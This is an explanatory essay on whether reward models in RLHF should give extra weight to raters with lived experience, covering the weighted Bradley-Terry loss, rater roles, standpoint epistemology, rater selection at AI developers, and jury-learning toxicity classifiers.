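# Should reward models give more weight to raters with relevant lived experience, and how could that experience be verified?

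## How raters' choices become a reward, and where extra weight can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score learned from people's judgements. Developers use it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or good sense about danger, are easier to recognise than to write down. The people who make the judgements are raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers.

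Each rater's judgement usually counts equally. Some researchers would give more weight to people who have lived with an illness, in poverty or under harassment when they judge answers on that subject, because they may notice things other raters miss. Other researchers would rather use a representative panel with equal votes, reserve extra weight for raters who do well on a test, or let affected people help write the rules the model follows. All of these proposals would change some part of the process that turns raters' choices into a reward.

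### From a choice to a score

Training starts with a model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking was split into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

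The link between choices and numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, every answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%. Adding five to every score would not change any prediction, so the data determine only the gaps.

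Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice a program minimises a loss, and giving raters different weights adds one symbol to it:

Loss = − Σ w_i × log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The sum runs over all comparisons, and w_i is the weight of the rater who made comparison i. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. A comparison with a weight of 10 contributes as much to the loss as ten identical comparisons, each with a weight of 1.

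Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers to a question about leaving a violent partner. Ninety prefer A and ten prefer B. With equal weights, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance of A winning matches A's share of the vote, which makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(90/10) = ln 9 = 2.20. Now suppose the ten who chose B have all left a violent partner, and the designers give each of them a weight of ten. B then has a total weight of 100 to A's 90, so the reward gap becomes ln(90/100) = −0.11 and B ranks higher. A weight of nine would produce a tie, and a weight of three would leave A ahead by ln 3 = 1.10.

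The size of the gap matters as well as its sign because of how the last step of training uses the scores. Liu and colleagues describe the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A constant, τ, sets how heavy the penalty is. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). If the model began equally likely to give either answer and τ is 1, training on the unweighted ratings makes it give A nine times as often as B, which matches the vote. With τ at 0.1, the ratio is nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to one, and the ten dissenters have almost no effect. With the tenfold weight and the same τ of 0.1, the model gives B about 2.9 times as often as A. So a weight just past the tipping point makes the model favour the experienced raters' answer, but far less strongly than it favoured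 A without the weight.

In practice, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to limit costs, so no item received 100 votes. The reward model instead pools choices across similar prompts. A weight attached to a person applies to everything that person rates, so a survivor of domestic violence would also count tenfold on poems and spreadsheets. To avoid that, the weight has to depend on the item as well as the rater, and somebody has to decide which items each experience is relevant to.

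Equal weight per comparison also does not mean equal weight per person. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a team at the AI developer Anthropic treated all comparisons as "of equal weight", but roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The data were therefore already weighted heavily toward the people who completed the most comparisons, and it is hard to see a principled reason for that.

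### Five points of entry

Multiplying the loss is the most explicit way to give some raters more influence, but a developer can also do it earlier, through recruitment. In a pool with ninety other raters, hiring ninety survivors and counting every vote equally produces the same balance as hiring ten survivors and giving each a weight of nine, but the survivors' share then reflects the judgement of ninety people rather than ten.

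A developer can also route items, sending questions about domestic violence to raters with first-hand experience of it and other questions elsewhere. This keeps raters' extra influence from spreading to subjects outside their experience. OpenAI used an early, crude form of routing for InstructGPT when it generally told its contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise.

Another option is to train a separate model for each group and decide later whose scores to use. Jury learning, in which an operator gives seats to chosen groups, takes a similar approach. The weights then stay visible, and an operator can change them without collecting new data, but each group has to supply enough judgements to train its model.

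The last place extra weight can enter is the writing of rules. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers in place of raters, using principles that people wrote. There are no rater choices to weight at that stage, so lived experience can enter only through the people who draft the principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes both training aimed at the values in a written constitution and paid workers who choose between answers.

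### Experience, identity and expertise

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want the preferences of labelers from that group "weighted more heavily". Their suggestion concerns group membership, which is different from lived experience.

Suppose raters are judging an answer to a woman whose former partner keeps turning up outside her workplace. A rater who has been stalked has relevant lived experience. A female rater shares a demographic identity with the woman but may never have been stalked, though some men have. A police officer trained to assess stalking risk has professional expertise but may never have felt the fear of being stalked.

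Using one of these as a stand-in for another can give most of the extra weight to the wrong raters. Suppose 50 of 100 raters are women, and eight of the ten raters who have experienced stalking are women. If a designer gives extra weight to all the women in the hope of reaching those ten, 84% of it goes to women without that experience, and none goes to the two men who have it.

### What the rater is for

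Whether any of this weighting makes sense depends on what the designers want from a rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which most published work leaves unstated.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. A rater should answer as the designers would, and if the designers disagree with a rating, they have no reason to let it stand.

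When raters serve as a source of evidence, they tell the designers something the designers did not know. This may be a fact, such as whether advice is dangerous, or what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore such a judgement because they disagree with it are being irrational, like someone who ignores a witness.

When raters act as an authority, their judgement binds the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

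Each role affects how a developer should run the work. The table follows Coyne, with evidence split by what it is evidence of.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgement | Which answer best fits company policy | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among raters | A majority verdict usually suffices; disagreement is noise |
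| Evidence of facts | People with knowledge or good judgement in the domain | Whether the output is true or harmful, given what the rater knows | By agreement among raters | A majority verdict is defensible |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people good at reading the community | Whether most people would find the output offensive | By neither of these measures | Keep the percentages, since the spread of opinion is the finding |
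| Authority | A random, representative draw | Whether the system should be able to produce the output | By neither of these measures | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Whether raters with lived experience should get extra weight depends on the row. In the earlier example, ninety raters preferred A and ten survivors preferred B. Under extension, giving the ten extra weight is pointless because the designers can read both answers and decide for themselves. Coyne allows one exception. If the designers want the model to track real harm, the raters should be people who can detect it, and the case becomes one about evidence.

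If the ratings are evidence of a fact, the weight should depend on how accurate the raters are. Perhaps A tells the reader to announce her departure in advance, and the ten know how dangerous that can be. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that social position shapes what people can know, to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. In that case, having diverse raters matters more than having each group in proportion. But a weight of ten is right only if the ten are that much more reliable on this kind of question, which somebody would have to measure. If the ratings are instead evidence of what the public thinks, the tenfold weight distorts the 90–10 split they were meant to measure. Weighting would then help only to correct a sample with too few survivors.

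When raters serve as an authority, the issue is fairness, and a finding that survivors judge more accurately would not settle it. The panel's legitimacy depends on its being representative, which is a reason not to give anyone extra votes. Coyne also notes a view that minorities should have some influence even where their numbers would not earn them a seat, and says that weighting by group may be appropriate when a minority's preferences differ sharply from the majority's. How much more say the people most affected should get is a question for political philosophy.

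Coyne advises splitting the task into parts and choosing a role for each: extension for tone, evidence for a medication dose, authority for whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. This seems right, though Coyne concedes that it is difficult to trade the parts off when they conflict. An answer about leaving a violent partner involves both facts about danger and a view about how far to push a frightened person, but a rater gives one verdict on the whole answer. Some combinations of roles are also incoherent. For example, a developer cannot select raters for agreeing with it and then claim that they speak with independent authority.

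### Who the raters have been

The early projects mostly selected raters for agreement with the researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave an outside labelling company written instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. But when raters picked the best of four texts, they matched the researchers' choice only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. OpenAI screened raters more strictly for InstructGPT. It tested candidates on flagging sensitive speech and ranking answers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with its researchers on each, and graded their written responses to delicate prompts.

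Such a screen works against any later weighting for experience. A candidate who disagrees with the researchers because she knows something they don't gets the same mark as a careless one. OpenAI also wanted raters who could spot content offensive to many different groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Coyne treats this as a minor case of a pipeline working against its own aim, since it seeks independent knowledge from people selected for agreement. The cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective, so nobody can say how many knowledgeable dissenters the screen excluded.

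Who the raters were may have made little difference for most prompts. When OpenAI trained reward models on four fifths of its contractors, the models predicted the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model were tagged as sensitive content. The argument over lived experience therefore seems to concern a fairly small share of what people ask, although these contractors had all passed the same screen, which would tend to make them alike.

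Anthropic's 2022 project filtered raters more lightly. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time. The project did not select raters for particular experience, but the light filtering left room for articulate raters who saw things differently, and Coyne counts it as a case of the evidence role.

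Few developers seem to have looked for relevant lived experience when choosing raters. Kapania and Taylor (2023), in *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, interviewed 16 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 44, and found that they talked thoughtfully about diversity among annotators but rarely designed for it. Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, a summary by a co-author of that study, adds that practitioners often chose annotators by proxies such as language or location and rarely considered experiential knowledge. Many did not know who their annotators were, because an outside platform had hired them and legal and privacy constraints made it hard to ask. The sample is small, but Arzberger and colleagues (2026) similarly write that annotators are "routinely treated as interchangeable instruments".

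Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (December 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of the training data for Claude 4, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources. The passage on crowd workers in the Claude Opus 5 system card covers fair pay and safe working conditions but doesn't mention the workers' backgrounds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Some of these people were there to attack the models rather than compare answers. To weight raters by lived experience, a developer in that position would first have to get information about that experience from its vendors, or have the vendors collect it.

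## The case for giving more weight to people who have lived through it

Developers rarely ask what their raters have lived through. The main philosophical argument for asking comes from standpoint theory, which feminist scholars developed in the 1970s and 1980s from an older idea about social class. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces the theory to Hegel's thoughts on how slavery looks different from the slave's life than from the master's. Marx, Engels and the philosopher Georg Lukács extended Hegel's idea to workers under capitalism. Hartsock's *The Feminist Standpoint* (first published in 1983) applied it to the division of labour between men and women.

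Harding borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for people's bodies and the places where people live, which frees men from doing it. The better women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work, and the more natural it seems to them. Someone who starts by looking at these women's lives will ask why the work falls to them, a question the men have little reason to ask.

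Standpoint theorists make several claims that readers often confuse. One is that people's position in society shapes what they know. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls this the situated knowledge thesis, and it applies to everyone, including employers. The stronger inversion thesis is that people who are worse off may know some things better than people who are better off. The achievement thesis is that people gain a standpoint through reflection, usually with others, and not simply by belonging to a group or by suffering. A standpoint in the strict sense is a critical understanding of how power works and how it affects one's own view.

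Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes between having an advantage on a question and having a standpoint. A disadvantaged position can give someone the advantage, making her more likely to be right because she has more of the relevant evidence or handles it more competently. A standpoint requires "consciousness-raising", in which people meet, compare experiences and work out what explains the patterns. Toole likens this to professional training. On this account, living through oppression is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage, and neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint.

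### An answer about harassment

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a senior man in her office has brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and that after the Christmas party he cornered her in the lift and kissed her. She now takes the stairs. She likes his wife, and asks how to keep things pleasant. A rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A suggests that he may have misread her friendliness and recommends mentioning it to him lightly in private. Answer B calls his behaviour sexual harassment, advises her to keep dated notes, and warns that confronting him alone may make things worse.

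The user's story is that of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) retells it from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice*. Wood developed back and neck pains, asked for a transfer, and quit when she did not get one. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, she did not know how to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal. She did not get unemployment benefit. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, the wrong done to people who lack the concepts to understand and describe their own experience. Women later produced the concept of sexual harassment by comparing experiences like Wood's. Fricker's *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* (1999) had already argued that powerful people have an unfair advantage in shaping how a society understands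 itself.

Having been harassed could help a rater judge this item in a few ways. She may know more of the facts, such as how a man like this tends to react to a light word in private, or what happens to a complaint that gives no dates. Wylie draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who used the term "outsider within" for the position of Black women working as domestics in white households. Wylie's main example is Blanche, the fictional housekeeper in Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Her employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She learns their secrets from their conversations and rubbish, then checks what she has learned with other people who know the town's white families from the inside.

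Blanche also has a stake in reading her employers' characters correctly, because her living depends on it, and they have no comparable need to read hers. Tilton (2024) argues more generally in *That's Above My Paygrade* that people harmed by a social arrangement have an incentive to find out how it works, and that they feel friction when the usual story about them doesn't match what they know of themselves. A woman whose colleagues once told her she must have encouraged it will probably notice the same suggestion in answer A.

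People who have lived through something may also have concepts for it that others lack. For sexual harassment, this advantage must have shrunk since Wood's day, because almost everyone now knows the phrase. Toole thinks some of it remains, because a person can know the term and still see harmless flirtation where someone with a feminist standpoint sees harassment. If that is right, the advantage should be largest for experiences that the public has only begun to name, and it should fade as the names spread.

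### The argument in five premises

These points support an argument for weighting that treats raters as a source of evidence, in Coyne's sense, rather than as stand-ins for the designers or as a small legislature.

1. What people know and notice depends partly on their position in society and on what has happened to them.
2. On some topics, people who have lived through a situation tend to judge answers about it better than people who have not.
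3. When every comparison counts the same, the more numerous raters without the experience outweigh those who have it, and the reward model fails to learn what they know.
4. Developers can tell, well enough, which raters have the better judgement.
5. Giving those raters' comparisons more weight is a good way of getting what they know into the reward model.

So, on those topics, developers should give more weight to raters with lived experience.

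Hardly anyone disputes that what people know depends on their social position. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò (2020) endorses the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's view that the core of standpoint theory follows from ordinary empiricism plus a modest assumption about how society affects what people look for and find. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute, because people who know different things don't necessarily judge better.

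### Do people who lived through it judge better?

The philosopher Lidal Dror doubts that experiencing oppression in itself gives anyone better knowledge of how oppression works. Vanello describes Dror's thought experiment about Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement. Jane knows every fact about the oppression of Black Americans, including the moral facts, but she has never experienced it and doesn't know what it feels like. Dror finds it implausible that she must therefore understand American racism less well. Dror thinks oppressed people do tend to know more about oppression, because they tend to have more relevant experience and more reason to care, but that other people could in principle learn as much.

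Vanello replies that Dror overlooks how a woman who has been harassed has to fit the harassment into the story of her own life. The pain of doing so is part of what makes harassment wrong, so she understands an aspect of the wrong that a bystander cannot understand in the same way. Vanello does not say that this makes the woman better placed overall. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, go further and argue that some knowledge of oppression is irreducibly emotional, and that people in dominant positions cannot have it even in principle.

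A developer can leave most of this dispute open. Raters are contractors working through a queue, and unlike Jane, most of those who have never been harassed have probably not studied harassment either. If the developer's raters who have been harassed tend to know more about it than the others, that is enough to justify giving them some extra weight.

The dispute does matter for one question, whether an answer will hurt the person who reads it. Dror concedes that people on the receiving end have special access to whether something hurts. If the developer wants to know whether answer A would make the user feel blamed, the reaction of someone who has been in her position is close to a direct measurement. Vanello dislikes this picture because it reduces people to detectors, like smoke alarms. That seems a fair complaint about pairwise comparison in general, which records that a rater preferred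 B but not why.

Tilton argues against a stronger claim, that people in dominant positions face inescapable limits on what they can know about other people's oppression. Tilton compares two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, which Gerda Lerner had criticised in 1972. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but not inevitable. Tilton also thinks the strong claim is politically harmful, because it gives people an excuse not to learn. Giving survivors' ratings of harassment more weight could give a developer the same excuse, since the rest of the team could leave understanding harassment to the survivors.

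The case for weighting can survive this objection, since it needs only an average difference between raters with and without the experience. Tilton agrees that daily life gives marginalised people evidence and incentives that others lack, and disputes only the claim that others cannot gain the same understanding. The objection does rule out ignoring the other raters altogether or treating the extra weight as permanent.

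People with lived experience can also lack relevant knowledge. Wylie, following the philosopher Uma Narayan, gives the example of workers in Mexico's export factories. They know intimately how managers extract work from them, but they may lack the information to explain why the factory moved there from West Virginia or might leave for Indonesia. Similarly, a survivor of harassment may know exactly how a private confrontation goes but not know the deadline for a legal claim. An employment lawyer is the better rater if answer B gets that deadline wrong.

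Another difficulty is that much of what people call lived experience, such as having had chemotherapy, is not oppression, so standpoint theory gives little direct support for weighting it. The case there has to rest on the fact that people learn from what they go through. Tilton discusses a modest view of this sort from the philosopher Quill Kukla, whose examples include disabled people knowing where buildings don't work for them and city dwellers knowing how to move through a crowd. Tilton finds this view too modest to count as standpoint theory, because a car mechanic knows about cars in much the same way. For weighting raters, though, it may be enough, and it is easier to defend than standpoint theory.

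### What equal counting does to a minority view

Harding's best-known argument is relevant to the claim that equal counting loses what experienced raters know. She argues that ordinary scientific method catches individuals' mistakes but is bad at catching assumptions that the whole community shares, because nobody inside the community is in a position to question them. She therefore considers ordinary objectivity too weak and proposes a "strong objectivity" in which researchers deliberately start from marginalised lives to bring those assumptions into view. Checking raters by how far they agree has the same weakness, since it cannot flag a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

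*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, a rater far from the average is statistically biased, but she is not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community in question and know more about the context than the other raters, in which case the average may be the prejudiced label. The paper cites earlier work in which combined labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. It also points out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are whiter and younger than the US population.

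Counting raters equally therefore favours the largest group in the pool, and the pool's make-up is often an accident of hiring. This holds even when, as with most InstructGPT comparisons, only one person labels each item. If a tenth of the raters have been harassed and the developer assigns items at random, about nine in ten harassment questions go to someone who hasn't been. But Fleisig and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the word "may". A rater far from the average could know something the others don't or could be wrong, and the distance alone doesn't show which.

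*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) applies feminist epistemology to RLHF. The researchers worry about what they and others call the "tyranny of the crowd worker", where a small set of annotators, or the people who write the guidelines, decide what a model treats as good for everyone. Their example is the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", which some people read as hate speech and others as political frustration. People may also agree on a value but disagree about what it requires in a given case, or about how it ranks against other values.

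This is weaker support for weighting than it first seems. If the right answer depends on the user's situation, replacing the majority's single score with the survivors' single score still ignores differences between users. A woman who cannot afford to lose her job may need a different answer from one who already has another offer. Arzberger and colleagues propose recording the situations behind people's judgements and letting the model adapt while in use, which is a bigger change than giving some raters more weight.

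*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions seven open reward models dating from 2023 reflect. In one experiment, each model scored every possible reply to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into a spread of opinion and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting the models to take a particular group's side overcame their biases, which is a reason to address the problem during training.

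These models match some groups better than others, but Elle did not test whether counting raters equally caused this, and the pattern doesn't seem to simply favour powerful groups. How well the models matched different ethnic groups also varied much more from model to model (a correlation of 0.3), so the study is weak evidence that reward models consistently favour one ethnicity. The claim that counting raters equally can hide a minority's knowledge seems arithmetically correct, but how often this happens is less clear.

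### Proof of membership is not proof of a standpoint

At best, a developer can establish that a rater belongs to a group or has had an experience. If the achievement thesis is true, neither fact shows that the rater has a standpoint. Wood, for example, had been harassed but could not find the words for it. Both Toole and Tilton admit that they have no criterion for deciding who has achieved a standpoint, and Tilton adds that the difficulty is the same for marginalised people as for anyone else. They can reasonably set this problem aside, but a developer has to address it when assigning weights to raters.

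An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten raters out of 100 have been harassed. Six of those ten, and 18 of the other 90, understand harassment well enough to see what is wrong with answer A. With equal weights, these informed raters hold 24% of the total weight. If the developer gives everyone who has been harassed a weight of five, the informed raters' share rises to 48 out of 140, or 34%. If the developer could instead give the weight of five to the 24 informed raters, their share would be 120 out of 196, or 61%.

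Experience is a usable but imprecise proxy for understanding in this example. Three quarters of the informed raters get no extra weight, and four people get it without the understanding that was supposed to justify it. The proxy would fail completely if only two of the ten harassed raters were informed, the same rate as among everyone else, because the extra weight would then leave the informed share at 20%. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, accepts social position as a proxy for sources of knowledge that one cannot observe. This implies that the proxy becomes less useful as a developer learns to observe the understanding directly.

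One defence of the proxy is that people sometimes notice things without having achieved a standpoint. Wylie describes the archaeologists who began to study gender in the late 1980s. Most were women, yet nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie argues that simply being women in a strongly masculine field alerted some of them to questions their colleagues had never asked. A rater may likewise sense, without a theory of why, that answer A blames the user.

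Táíwò raises a different problem, about which members of a group get asked. A freelance journalist called Helen once offered Táíwò a story she had dropped because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. The advantages that separated Táíwò from people in such neighbourhoods also made the offer likely. Táíwò calls the general result "elite capture", in which the best-off members of a group come to control what others do on its behalf.

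Paid rating also filters people, because it requires a computer, spare hours and a vendor's approval. An office worker who was harassed is therefore more likely to become a rater than a hotel cleaner who was harassed on a night shift, and a weight of five would then multiply the office worker's opinion of what the cleaner should do. Tying the weight to a specific experience rather than a group would avoid Helen's mistake, since neither she nor Táíwò had lived in such a neighbourhood. But it would not bring in the cleaner, whom the developer would have to recruit. Táíwò grants that the person who receives the deference may still know more than anyone else in the room, so the objection is mainly to treating her as a representative.

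Critics also accuse standpoint theory of essentialism, or treating all women, or all Black people, as if they shared one nature and outlook. Wylie answers that standpoint theorists reject this, and that their categories describe positions in a system of power, which arose historically and can change. In support, Wylie cites Harding's observation that the traits some theorists attributed to women closely resembled those that advocates of a pan-African world view attributed to Africans of both sexes. This suggests that a shared position explains the traits better than anything about being female.

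This reply works better as a defense of the theory than of a table of weights. Giving all women the same multiplier treats them as interchangeable, whatever the designers believe, and Fleisig and colleagues report that demographic differences explain only part of why annotators disagree. Weighting by experience instead of identity helps, but people who have been harassed also disagree with each other, and giving them all the same weight hides that disagreement.

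### Is a heavier vote the right tool?

Even if experienced raters know more and a developer can find them, that doesn't necessarily mean their votes should count for more. Harding argues that everyone's research should start with questions from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. That sounds more like a reason to have survivors write test prompts, or explain what is wrong with answer A, than to give their votes extra weight. Giving a survivor's preference for B a weight of five still doesn't show whether the problem with A was the hint of blame or the advice to confront the man alone.

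Táíwò's favourite example supports the same conclusion. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River. Within a month residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell, while the state's environmental department insisted that it was safe. The residents' experience alerted them to the problem, but deference would not have helped them much. To establish what was in the water, they recruited scientists with laboratories and handed out sampling kits to neighbours, and they proved that an official report was fraudulent.

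The case for giving these raters more weight is partly practical, since a weight is easy to add to the existing training. Vanello suggests that people who have reflected on being wronged could act as "moral trainers" for those who have not. This would spread their knowledge further, but it would require much more of them than choosing between two answers. Weighting makes sense as an easy supplement to asking people for their reasons, but not as a replacement, because it would leave most of what they know unused.

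### The version that survives

In defending standpoint theory, Wylie claims only that some positions give an advantage on some projects, and that it takes evidence to find out which. Applied to reward models, this supports a narrower conclusion than the five premises were meant to support. Developers should give extra weight to raters who have lived through a situation, on questions that depend on what such people are well placed to notice, if evidence shows that they judge those questions better. The size of the weight should depend on how much better they judge them.

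In the harassment example, a rater who had been harassed would get more say on whether answer A blames the user and whether a private word is likely to backfire, but not on legal deadlines. A caseworker who had spent years helping people make complaints could earn the same weight by judging equally well.

Evidence for the extra weight would have to come from something other than the raters' own confidence. Researchers can study whether confronting a harasser tends to make things worse. It is harder to establish whether an answer sounds like blame, and the developer would probably have to show the answer to people in the user's position who had no part in the rating. If the other raters noticed the same things, or learned to, the developer should remove the extra weight.

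## Jury learning: software that gives seats to chosen groups

Jury learning is the most developed attempt to build a system that gives some raters more say on some questions. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed it for moderating online comments. It is a toxicity classifier, not a reward model, but both learn from many people's ratings to score texts that nobody has rated.

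An ordinary toxicity classifier learns from the raters' average or majority verdict. Gordon and colleagues object that this settles disagreements without anyone deciding whose view should win. Their system instead predicts what each rater would say about a new comment, and an operator chooses whose predicted opinions count.

### From ratings to a verdict

The system predicts a rater's score much as a film service predicts what a viewer will enjoy. It represents each comment, each rater and each group as a list of numbers. A group's numbers draw on the ratings of everyone who shares a trait, which helps when each person has rated only a few comments. A rater's numbers capture how she differs from her groups. A neural network combines all three lists into a predicted rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Other viewers have usually rated a film already, but the comment is always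 new, so the system has to rely on how the rater judged similar ones.

The operator then assigns each of twelve seats, the usual number on an American jury, to a group. A group can be as broad as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The software draws a matching rater at random for each seat, predicts that person's rating, and averages the twelve predictions. It does this for 100 juries with the same make-up and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

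Using the median limits the effect of an unusual jury or a few badly predicted raters, though it can't correct an error that affects a whole group. The software also shows how many of the 100 juries reached the opposite verdict, so the operator can see whether the result depended on which individuals were drawn.

The seats can change with the topic. In one example, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a comment contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". Like routing, this gives groups extra influence only on relevant subjects. Hashtags are a crude way to detect a topic, since most comments that harass women don't contain "#metoo". Gordon and colleagues suggest that topic-detection software could replace them.

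The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If p_k is the number of seats group k has now and q_k is the number it would have afterwards, the software minimises

Σ (p_k − q_k)²

while keeping twelve seats and moving the average across the threshold. Suppose a jury has six men with an average predicted rating of 0.7 and six women with an average of 1.2. The overall average is 0.95, so the comment counts as not toxic. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average only to 0.99, but replacing two raises it to 1.03 and reverses the verdict. An operator who sees this knows that the decision was close and that it turned on gender.

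### The people behind the seats

The ratings came from an earlier study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In it, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. The researchers recruited the raters on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour. Raters reported their own gender, race, sexual orientation and other traits, and could decline to answer.

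Collecting five ratings per comment was a compromise between cost and precision. In a pilot with ten ratings per comment, the average was close to its final value by the fifth rating for 78% of comments. But five ratings are too few to include every group. About 16% of the raters identified as LGBTQ+, so if comments went to raters at random, around 42% had no LGBTQ+ rater. If an operator gives LGBTQ+ people seats for one of those comments, all of their votes are predictions.

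Based on the same figure, if LGBTQ+ raters get four of the twelve seats, each of them has about 2.6 times as much weight as any other rater.

Kumar and colleagues also asked raters whether they had been the target of toxic content, and 29% said they had. This is the closest thing in the data to relevant lived experience. Gordon and colleagues do not list it among the traits they used, so their results are about group identity and do not cover weighting by experience.

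### How well the system predicts raters

Gordon and colleagues held back 5,000 comments and compared the predicted ratings with the real ones. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment regardless of the rater, was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of jury learning that used only the raters' group traits was off by 0.81. The full version, which also used each rater's individual identity, was off by 0.61.

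Group traits therefore accounted for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement, a little under a third. This counts against weighting by group alone, because a rater's own past ratings help to predict her judgement much more than knowing that she is a liberal Black woman does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that language models usually predict people's ratings better from individual identity than from demographic traits.

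Some of those individual differences may just be differences in strictness. If one rater scores everything a point higher than another, the system can predict both much better when it is given their identities. Strictness has no effect when raters compare two answers, as they do in RLHF, because it shifts both scores equally. Rater identities might therefore help a reward model less than they helped here.

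The system also narrowed the differences in prediction error between groups. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters, whose ratings the standard classifier had predicted best among the racial groups tested. This is probably the paper's strongest result, because it shows that a single score had misrepresented Black raters' opinions in particular. But these tests measure how well the system predicts people's ratings, not whether those ratings are right.

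### What moderators did with the seats

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to see how people would allocate jury seats. Each moderator looked at sample comments from a fictional platform and chose the makeup of a jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two whose moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

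These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data, or about nine of twelve seats. The form may have encouraged this. Only one of its seven racial categories was White, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly would have given about ten to non-White jurors.

On average, the moderators' juries reached a different decision from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive, with two raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments likely to split opinion, so a jury would probably change fewer decisions on ordinary posts.

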